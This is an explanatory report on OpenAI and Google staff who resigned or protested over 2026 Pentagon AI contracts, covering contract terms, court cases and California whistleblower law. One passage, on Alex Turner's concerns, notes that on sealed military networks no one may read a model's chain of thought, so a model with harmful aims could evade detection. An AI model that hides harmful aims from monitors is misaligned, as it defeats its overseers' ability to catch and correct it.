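# AI Lab Employees Who Resign or Speak Out over Military Contracts, and Their Legal Protection in California

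## How AI companies came to sell to the US military, and what their employees objected to

In 2026 the largest American AI developers agreed to supply their models to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War) for classified military work. These were large language models, the general-purpose software behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Some researchers and managers left OpenAI and Google, and hundreds of their colleagues objected but stayed. The objections were mostly about the wording of contracts. Both companies have their headquarters in California, so California law and federal labour and whistleblower law largely determine what their current and former employees may say, and to whom. How much these laws protect each person depends on what they did and what they objected to.

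### How the earlier restrictions fell

Until 2024, Google and OpenAI both had written limits on military work. When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, it promised that DeepMind's technology would never be used for military or weapons purposes. In 2018, after a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. OpenAI's terms of service prohibited "military and warfare" use until 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Google dropped its bans on 4 February 2025, in a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

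The 2018 list and OpenAI's usage ban were company policies, which a company can withdraw as freely as it adopts them. An employee who reports only that the employer has abandoned its principles has therefore not reported a violation of the law.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, join its staff in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future models. Anthropic, which later became known for its refusal, signed too. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that such close cooperation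 "casts some doubt" on the limits the companies claim to have set.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The 2025 deals covered prototypes. The dispute began when the Pentagon wanted the models on its classified networks and wanted suppliers to stop restricting their use. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy. According to *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by the reseller Carahsoft, the strategy's tasks include adding "any lawful use" language to AI contracts within 180 days, or by 8 July. Such terms let the government use a model for any purpose it considers legal, with no binding limits set by the supplier.

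Anthropic's existing terms barred the use of Claude for domestic surveillance and for lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The company would not drop these restrictions. In the last week of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until Friday 27 February to drop them or be designated a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of military systems. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered the government to phase out the company's tools within six months, as The Intercept (2026) reported, and Hegseth issued the designation on 3 March.

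OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on the day the deadline expired. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". Critics doubted that it protected civil liberties, and Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework it (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on surveillance on 2 March. xAI also signed, and Google followed in late April. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) listed Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that had accepted similar terms by early May.

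Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, and the two courts disagreed. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures provisionally in March and struck them down on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no hearing first. Her order lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but bars the government from punishing Anthropic more widely for a disagreement over terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

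The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, in a challenge brought under a 2018 supply chain security law. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract barred its use in a military operation then under way. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority addressed free speech by finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it thought essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or extract data from it, not at a contractor that openly enforces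 its own terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued from the court's record that it would probably agree. Even if Anthropic wins, it may regain little business. In September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90% of the classified AI work had already moved off Anthropic's models and that he expected the rest to follow within the month, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

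The dispute showed staff at OpenAI and Google that an AI lab could refuse, but it also gave their managers an example of the possible consequences.

### What the contracts allow

No company has published its whole contract, so the comparison of the main terms below relies on incomplete information. OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's terms are known from press reports, and Anthropic's from its public statements and the court cases.

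| | Anthropic (terms it sought) | OpenAI (27 February, amended 2 March) | Google (late April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Military use, with two bans | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban, even where the law permits the use | Model will not "independently direct" them where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
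| Surveillance of Americans | Ban on mass surveillance, even where the law permits it | "Shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Safety filters | Anthropic builds in its own restrictions | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must adjust them at the government's request |
| Supplier's veto over a lawful use | Only through the two bans | None in the published text | None |

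OpenAI's clause on weapons forbids the model to direct a weapon by itself only where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so it adds no restriction of its own. Those rules can change, though OpenAI says its contract fixes the laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published text cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control gives no date. In June Trump ordered a revision of that directive within 90 days. Which version binds the Pentagon under OpenAI's contract is at least open to argument.

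OpenAI relies more on engineering. It supplies the model only through the cloud and will not install it on "edge devices", such as a drone's own computer. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on such a device. The argument is reasonable but limited. Today's large models are too big and slow to run on a drone, as a DeepMind researcher who objected to Google's deal told Nolan, but a model in a data centre can still help officers choose whom to strike. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran.

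OpenAI's amendment made a real difference on surveillance. American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers, and a language model can assemble scattered purchases into a picture of someone's life, so a promise to obey the law does not prevent this practice. The wording of 2 March bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI adds that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that the Pentagon describes as incidental, and the protection covers only US persons and nationals.

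Google's contract covers the same two subjects but uses "should not", which records an expectation, rather than "shall not", which creates a duty. If one side breaches a duty, the other has a remedy, and OpenAI has pointed out that it could terminate its contract. Legal experts told Nolan that Google's wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, found some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance in OpenAI's text but none in Google's. He also warned that OpenAI had published a smaller portion of its contract, and that unpublished clauses might undermine the published ones.

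The companies differ most over who controls the safety filters, meaning the training and software that make a model decline certain requests. In Bullock's reading, Google has to change any filter that blocks something lawful the government wants. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its filters and will not supply a model with "guardrails off".

Documents that surfaced in September complicated OpenAI's account. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a contract version numbered P00003 described models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, recorded OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. OpenAI replied that the passage came from a Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the language and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Justice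 Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told The Intercept hours later to disregard that, and eventually said it was not the final text. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. Both denials may well be true, but outsiders cannot check them because the government blacked out everything under the same heading in the 27 February version.

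That February document also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run operations. Its "System Oversight" section is also entirely redacted. The Google and xAI papers released so far contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may include one.

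### The case for the terms, and the objections

The government argues that the military must be able to rely on its AI systems and that suppliers should not control their use. In the June directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump complained of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without government approval. On this view, a supplier that can switch off a tool during an operation has a kind of command over the operation without answering to elected civilians, as commanders do through the chain of command. The memorandum also makes commanders responsible for keeping AI use within the Constitution and the privacy laws. The majority in the D.C. Circuit took a similar view, holding that the President and the Secretary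 should balance the competing risks.

Some critics of the companies partly agree. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that private corporations should not make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". She objects that public limits are missing, and a corporate veto would not provide them.

OpenAI argued that the US military needs strong models because its potential adversaries are adopting them, and that AI developers in a democracy should work with their government. It considers technical control, with its own cleared staff involved, a better safeguard than written usage policies, which it says other laboratories mainly relied on. It asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the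 military. As Nolan observed, it could also argue that its competitors had accepted such language and that refusal carried serious legal and business risks. What happened to Anthropic made those risks credible.

OpenAI's safeguards may conflict with the June memorandum. OpenAI relies on being able to run and update the classifiers, programs that detect forbidden uses. An update that blocked something the military was doing might count as a material modification, and the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policy. OpenAI signed its contract before the memorandum existed, and no public document explains how the memorandum affects these safeguards.

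Employees objected to more than the two disputed uses. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that Google had accepted that it "can't veto usage" and had settled for aspirational language. An anonymous colleague told Nolan that work to improve a general-purpose model might now harm people without enough oversight, and that staff could not see or verify how the model was used. The colleague also feared the precedent for more capable systems, and resented that Google had never clearly told its staff about the negotiations or the contract. The worry about verification has some support. When asked whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know.

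These complaints are serious, but almost none of them alleges a crime. The employees mainly objected that the Pentagon might do things that are lawful but, in their view, wrong. Whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report illegal conduct.

### Resigning, protesting and whistleblowing

Employment in California, as in nearly all of the United States, is at-will by default, which means either side may end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. An engineer can resign over a military contract without explaining why. Her employer can also dismiss her for complaining about it, unless a statute, a contract or a recognised public policy forbids dismissal for that reason. Objectors are legally protected only by these exceptions, each of which has its own conditions.

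Employees who resign need the least legal protection, because nobody can compel them to stay. But those who leave freely have not been dismissed, so they usually have no grounds to sue. The exception is constructive discharge, where the employer made conditions so intolerable that the law treats the resignation as a dismissal. Disgust at a military contract will rarely meet that test. Former employees are still bound by their duties of confidentiality.

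Protest means trying to change the employer's decision or rally others against it, through a petition, an open letter or a public statement. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so Anthropic could invoke it against the Pentagon, but an engineer whom Google dismissed for criticising the Pentagon could not invoke it against Google. Federal labour law protects concerted activity, which is joint action by employees over pay or working conditions, but it is hard to say whether the military use of a product counts as a working condition.

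Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, learned at work, to someone able to act on it. A protected disclosure is a report that a statute shields from retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion. Protection depends on what the report contains, who receives it and what the reporter reasonably believes, so sincerity alone is not enough. A researcher who tells a state agency that the Pentagon deal is immoral is probably not protected, because the agency is a valid recipient but a moral objection is probably not the kind of content the statute covers. If she has reason to believe that the company is helping to break a surveillance law but tells only a journalist, the content may qualify, but the journalist is not a valid recipient. An employee may sign a letter in March, report a suspected violation in April and resign in May, and a court would judge each act under different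 rules.

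## The people who resigned, and the reasons they gave

Caitlin Kalinowski, René Mayrhofer, Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori left OpenAI or Google in 2026 and publicly explained why. All four objected to military contracts, but for different reasons. Kalinowski thought AI had a place in national security but that OpenAI had moved too fast, while Liguori wanted no part in military work. These differences affect what protection each could have claimed, because whistleblower protection depends on the content of a complaint.

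### Kalinowski: a rushed decision at OpenAI

Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics team, announced her resignation on 7 March 2026, eight days after the company reached its agreement with the Pentagon. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but she thought OpenAI should have deliberated longer over the surveillance of Americans without court oversight and over weapons that kill without human authorisation. In a follow-up, she called this primarily a governance concern, because OpenAI had announced the deal before defining the guardrails. She added that she respected Altman and her colleagues.

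OpenAI replied that the agreement offered a workable path to responsible national security use and ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It had already added new wording on surveillance on 2 March, five days before she left. Better wording could narrow a gap in the contract, but she had objected to the order in which the company had done things, and new wording could not change that. Her charge of haste is well supported, since Altman himself had called the deal rushed. But haste is a management failing, and signing a contract too quickly is not in itself illegal.

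### Mayrhofer: a pacifist in Google's security team

In June several outlets reported that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who specialized in mobile security, had quit over the Pentagon contract. In *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell*, Mayrhofer (2026) recalled that when Google offered him the post of Director of Android Platform Security in 2017, "it was impossible to refuse". He and his family had qualms about Trump, who was already president, but Trump seemed contained, and "Google was a different company 9 years ago". His letter is subtitled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass".

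The headlines slightly overstated Rene Mayrhofer's role at Google. According to his Google Research staff profile, he had previously led the Android security team and was advising it while working at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria. He had no part in negotiating the contract and did not build the Gemini models it covers.

Mayrhofer sent his farewell note to colleagues on 18 May, according to TechSpot, and Business Insider obtained a copy. Mayrhofer had posted the note on his own website by 12 June, when *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported the resignation. He called the decision "unavoidable". eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reported that his notice period would run until 31 August.

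He described himself as a pacifist and a privacy advocate, so a better-drafted contract would probably not have satisfied him. The military work was also only part of his grievance. eWeek reported that he accused Google of retreating from earlier environmental and ethical commitments and complained of a lack of internal debate. Turner and an anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to the press both said that Google never properly told its staff about the deal.

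Unlike Kalinowski, Mayrhofer also touched on legality. He wrote that "any lawful purpose" had in practice already meant violations. His argument is about who decides what counts as lawful, since a promise to stay within the law protects nobody if the government breaks the law while insisting that it is complying. But he was accusing the government, and he did not identify a law that Google had broken by signing.

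Google had defended the contract before he wrote. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) says that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, responded to employees' concerns on 28 April, the day after the press reported the deal.

### Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind in San Francisco, tried for about three months to stop the contract before he resigned. He left on 9 June and published a long account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, on 15 July (Turner, 2026). *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* is a shorter version of the same argument and concentrates on the promises he thought Google had broken.

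Turner's campaign began over immigration enforcement. In January, Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department, and he set out to end those sales. He expanded the campaign when the Pentagon began to press AI companies for unrestricted terms.

He decided that he needed one person whose departure would hurt Google by itself. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he doubted that it would care if 100 research engineers quit. AI companies depend heavily on a few people they can hardly replace, so he first thought of recruiting ten of them, but then decided that even ten might be too many. If several senior people threatened to leave together, Google could offer some of them large retention bonuses (he imagined $15 million),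 and once a few accepted, the others would no longer trust one another to go through with it.

Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, 30th employee and joint leader of its Gemini project. Dean had publicly called the killing of Pretti "absolutely shameful". Turner wrote to him on 9 February, and Dean suggested emailing the chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud. None of them replied to Turner's emails, so he asked Dean to meet him for lunch.

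On 25 February, while attending a conference in Paris, Turner read about the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. The next day, in a DeepMind discussion channel, he urged the industry to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He noted their names and approached them privately, because he understood that Google disapproved of organising in large internal channels. Fortune (2026) also described obstacles to organising, reporting that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Project Maven revolt.

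Turner and a few friends then wrote a petition to Dean, which about 250 people in DeepMind and Google Research signed within a day or two. It asked Dean to use his influence to push for limits like Anthropic's. It requested protection from surveillance only for Americans, which Turner later regretted because he had conceded part of what he wanted before negotiations began. He told the signers not to share the petition outside the company, and by his account he spoke to no journalists during the campaign, but The New York Times reported on it. In March he persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic.

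Turner also looked for help outside Google. He had once worked in the laboratory of Stuart Russell, the best-known academic campaigner against autonomous weapons. Russell chairs the steering committee of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held the Paris conference. According to Turner, Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association and called the Pentagon's behaviour an "extortion racket" on stage. Turner also says that the audience was promised a poll of members after a nearly unanimous show of hands. The poll never took place and no statement appeared. Turner reports that the association's interim director gave him several reasons, including that time was short and that Anthropic had by then spoken for itself. Turner found the second reason unconvincing because Google did not sign until two months later.

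#### The contract framework

Turner expected that if Dean confronted Pichai, Pichai would ask what he wanted instead. Turner thought "Don't sign a bad deal" was too vague and would probably produce a contract that only looked better. He used his holidays to draft 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, and got comments on them from specialists in military and surveillance law. He later published the text as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, in a form that any AI supplier could adopt.

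The Framework has two standards. Under the standard on force, the supplier's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a human exercises appropriate control over each attack. An identifiable person has to form an independent judgment from the information available. A system fails if it produces recommendations too quickly, or in too great a number, for anyone to weigh them properly, even if an officer nominally approves each one. The standard would cover not only weapons that fire by themselves but also a chatbot in a data centre that helps compile a target list, a use that OpenAI's cloud-only safeguard does not rule out.

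The standard on profiling forbids using bulk data, including data that an agency buys from a broker, to make judgments about individuals whom investigators have not already identified on specific grounds. Individual analysis of Americans, or of anyone on American soil, would require a judge's order. People elsewhere would get weaker protection, with exceptions for authorised operations and for analysis that helps soldiers tell combatants from civilians. The supplier could still work on missile defence, logistics, translation and most research, so Turner was not asking Google to leave the defence business.

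To apply these standards, he proposed a Defense AI Review Body of seven senior staff appointed by the chief scientist. Four would come from AI research, two from the division that sells to government, and one would be an independent expert. Any contract that might touch either standard would go to the body before it was signed. The body would have ten business days to report, which could be extended once by ten more. It could find that a contract broke the standards, but it could not block the contract. All AI staff would be told once a year how many findings the chief executive had overridden. Management could not change or dissolve the body without giving those staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

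Turner included that last rule because Google had dropped its 2018 restrictions so easily. He also included provisions he expected to lose in negotiation, such as the body's right to take its concerns to the board.

Under the design, Google could have overridden the body and signed the same contract, adding only one more entry to an annual internal report. Turner accepted this obvious weakness to make the design palatable. The design also relied on the integrity of the chief scientist. Dean left in August, and under the published rules his power of appointment would then have passed to the body's chair.

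The Pentagon was an even bigger obstacle. The Framework requires the supplier to keep the model in its own cloud, monitor it and retain the ability to suspend it for any use that touches either standard. When a government asks for "all lawful use", the supplier must ask to see the legal memoranda behind the intended uses and decline any uses that fail its standards. The Pentagon's January strategy aimed to remove this kind of control. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused, but argues that Google could then have walked away, and that an earlier show of independence might have brought OpenAI and Anthropic into a common front.

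#### From the lunch to the resignation

Turner met Dean for lunch at Google's offices in Mountain View on 17 March. He proposed that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not disclosed the rest of the conversation.

After a week of trying to send the Framework up through managers, Turner sent it directly to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate it. They did not reply at first, then referred him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but told him to expect no answer for months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon had set a deadline of 8 July for its new terms, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. The senior staff never gave him an assessment. He acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about.

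Throughout March, he writes, senior managers had assured him that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He had circulated a memo predicting that it would, citing the company's many government contracts and its exposure to antitrust action. In late April he signed the letter in which more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work. He did not think a ban on all classified contracts was the right limit, but he preferred it to having no limit. At 11:45 one night, he learned from a group on the messaging app Signal that Google had signed the deal.

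Managers reassured staff that the military would have only "API access", which Turner thought was misleading. An API is an interface through which other software sends requests to a model. Normally those requests go to the supplier's servers, where the supplier can scan them for forbidden uses. Turner guesses that Google instead places servers inside a sealed military network, so that no requests reach the company. He has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but his guess is plausible because classified systems have to stay separate from commercial ones.

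If he is right, there is also a safety problem. Developers check advanced models for deception partly by reading the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Google's staff could not read it on a sealed network, and Turner doubts that the military has trained people to do so, so a model that had developed harmful aims would be harder to catch there than almost anywhere else.

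Google's contract was Turner's main reason for leaving, but he had started to consider it in February, partly because he thought he might do better safety work elsewhere. He says he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed. He did not join a competitor, and he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He described himself as unemployed when he published, and now works as an independent researcher.

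Turner is the only source for much of this story, including the unanswered messages, the managers' assurances and the fate of the Framework. Journalists or court records confirm the petition, the court brief and the contract. Turner is fairly careful to mark his guesses. The most important is that Dean never threatened to resign. Turner infers this from the result, reasoning that a real threat would have won at least one binding clause.

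### The 2018 pledge, and what its signers owe

Turner's sharpest criticism concerns a 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, Dean and other senior people at Google signed as individuals.

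Turner bases his argument on the word "support" in the pledge. The Pentagon wants autonomous weapons, and in 2026 it asked for more money for them than for the Marine Corps. Google has agreed to supply the Pentagon with its best models and has given up any power to refuse a lawful use. Turner thinks anyone who knows this and keeps building those models is supporting the weapons. He says signers can't honestly keep their names on the pledge and say nothing. They can explain publicly how staying at Google fits the pledge, say that they no longer hold to the pledge and why, or quit.

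His practical reason is that a pledge works only if other people believe it. If well-known signers stay silent when their employer sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants such weapons, governments and companies will conclude that safety-minded researchers do not act on their own red lines, and will take the next pledge less seriously.

The most direct reply is that failing to forbid a use is different from supporting it. The contract does not order an autonomous weapon, and Gemini is a general-purpose product. Turner answers that Google chose not to know, and that a blindfold "does not absolve responsibility". That seems right for the people who approved the terms, but it is less clear for an engineer who improves Gemini's translation or mathematics. If that work counts as "support", almost anyone at Google who contributes to the model would break the pledge. This problem weakens his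 demand that people leave more than his demand for an explanation, since a signer with a good answer would lose little by giving it.

Other replies are about influence. Hassabis has defended military work by saying that AI companies must work with democratic governments, and has said that he wanted a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up. He had earlier tried to place DeepMind under a partly independent board, but Pichai refused, and Hassabis came to doubt that such a board would act well under real pressure. Turner objects that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, with shares and friendships at stake and less transparency. He points out that the contract contained no binding limit even though Hassabis was at the table.

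The outcome is awkward for Hassabis, but Turner grants that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse. Turner also reports that Google dropped a bid for a drone contract after an ethics review, which suggests that insiders can stop some projects when the military purpose is clear from the start. Under "any lawful use" terms, the purpose may never become clear, so such a review would have little to examine.

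Commentators outside Google mostly drew lessons about institutions. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that this would not happen, and called the result a cautionary tale. Replying to the forum's copy of *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a former Google employee thought the company's structure had made the outcome predictable. Another reader attributed Anthropic's refusal to its legal form, which gives independent trustees a say over the company and lets it put its mission ahead of profit. Turner reaches a similar conclusion. He no longer thinks society can rely on principled individuals, and wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

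In law, the pledge helps an employee no more than Google's withdrawn principles do.

### Dean's departure

Dean left Google on 5 August, three weeks after Turner published his essay. He left to found Discovery Loop with three other senior Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. The company aims to automate experiments in fields such as drug discovery and clean energy. In a note added to his essay, Turner wrote that Dean had honoured his pledge and that Pichai had tried to keep Dean at Google.

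No public evidence links Dean's departure to the Pentagon contract, as Turner's note acknowledges. Some people in the field asked whether it had played a part, and a Google employee regretted losing one of the few powerful figures there who would speak up on moral questions. A new company with three eminent co-founders is reason enough to leave. Dean did stop working on Gemini, so he now satisfies even Turner's strict reading of the pledge, but his departure doesn't belong in a count of resignations in protest.

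Google reorganised its AI leadership on the same day. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman, as well as chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai presented the changes as a way to speed up the work and focus more on long-term AI and science. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) said the changes came amid delayed models, departures to competitors and pressure from employees, several of whom had by then said publicly that they resigned over the April contract.

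### Liguori: opposition to military work as such

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind's London headquarters as a research engineer in May 2023. Her team looked for beneficial uses of AI, and her own project aimed to route electricity through the grid with less waste. She came to call this work "building the nice face of the devil", as Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

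Liguori first objected to Google's work for Israel. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. Google has said this work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. Liguori learned more about the project while on maternity leave during the war in Gaza.

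When Liguori returned in August 2025, she sent her immediate colleagues a letter asking how a team devoted to "AI for good" could avoid mentioning Nimbus. Breese reports that openDemocracy has seen the letter. Liguori asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but she says a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and she says Google deleted those that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language.

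In April 2026, she and more than 600 others signed the letter to Pichai. The Pentagon contract ended her hope of changing the company from within. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the contract became public, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

Liguori's resignation letter urged colleagues to "stay human". She told Biddle that she could not work for a company that would help to kill people, or help build technology that made it easier to escalate the brutality of war. Her letter also raised objections beyond weapons. She no longer believed that general-purpose AI would do more good than harm in present conditions, and wrote that the race to deploy AI agents would "definitely be a net evil". She did not ask for better contract clauses, and Turner's Framework would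 not have resolved her main objections, because it would let Google keep selling AI to both militaries within limits.

Liguori took a legal risk by speaking because her contract contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. She told openDemocracy that she had been ready to be dismissed but found the prospect of Google suing her "different". In early November, about two weeks after she resigned, a Google executive told the company's British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise the company. Breese credits her with helping to bring about the change. The timing supports this, although Google may also have had other reasons.

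She also made the most serious accusation of the four, that Google is complicit in genocide, and she meant it literally, as an allegation of participation in an international crime. But that accusation concerns the contract with Israel, and her objection to the Pentagon's contract was mainly moral. Because she worked in London, any claim of hers would naturally start with British employment law, and California's statutes would probably not help.

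### Other departures

In late October the BBC reported that more DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to leave. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) summarised the report and said two researchers' departures had drawn new attention to the oversight that Google says it applies to its public-sector work. Wolman (2026), in *Google Deepens Its Ties with the Military, and Its AI Researchers Leave in Protest*, a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site Ynet, described a group who had resigned over the sale of AI for military use and who considered the oversight inadequate. Staff also feared that criticising the company might damage their careers, which may explain why so few leavers have given their names.

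Andreas Kirsch criticised the contract under his own name while he was a senior research scientist at DeepMind. On 28 April he wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). He thought the deal violated Google's old motto, "don't be evil". He stayed for some months, and he argued in the essay *Trust is not Governance*, much as Turner did, that staff should not have to depend on their leaders' good intentions. He has since left. Because he wrote the April posts well before he left, they are weaker evidence of his reasons for leaving than a resignation letter would be.

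Other AI researchers resigned in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with defence. Biddle distinguishes Liguori from a wave of people who quit because they feared that AI might one day turn against humanity. Mrinank Sharma's departure is also poor evidence of protest against military contracts. Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February, before the Pentagon issued its ultimatum. Gizmodo mocked his farewell letter as vague, describing its subject as "a deep concern for… something".

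### How the objections compare

The table sorts the reasons by what each person wanted to change. People who objected to the process wanted more deliberation or openness, while those who objected to the limits wanted different terms. People who oppose military work itself would reject the contract whatever its terms. The last column records whether anyone alleged a breach of law, because protection under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, depends on that.

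| | Process | Missing limits on use | Military work itself | Alleged breach of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalinowski (OpenAI) | Main objection: OpenAI announced the deal before defining guardrails | Yes, on surveillance and lethal autonomy | No; she accepts a role for AI in national security | None |
| Mayrhofer (Google) | Yes: no internal debate | Yes: he distrusted "any lawful purpose" | Yes, as a pacifist | In general terms, against the government |
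| Turner (DeepMind) | Yes: secrecy, and no evaluation of his proposal | Main objection | No; his Framework permits much defence work | None against Google; he warned of possible war crimes by the military |
| Liguori (DeepMind) | Yes: managers blocked discussion of Nimbus | Secondary | Main objection, covering both the US and Israel | Yes: complicity in genocide, over the Israeli contract |
| Unnamed DeepMind leavers (October reports) | Yes: fear of speaking up | Yes: inadequate oversight | For some, apparently | Unclear |

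## Letters, a court brief and a union drive by employees who stayed

Most of the employees who objected to the military contracts of 2026 kept their jobs. They wrote to their managers, signed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit and, in London, tried to win recognition for a union. Google staff had run a similar campaign in 2018 and largely succeeded, so organisers and the press compared the new campaigns with that one.

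### Project Maven, 2018

About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, and several resigned. Google's managers resisted at first, then chose not to renew the contract. For some years afterwards the company was wary of defence projects.

The protest achieved less than its reputation suggests. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), so the Pentagon still got its analysis. Staff at one company can rarely achieve more than that while its competitors are willing to take the work. The first large letter of 2026 was an attempt to get around this problem.

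### "We Will Not Be Divided"

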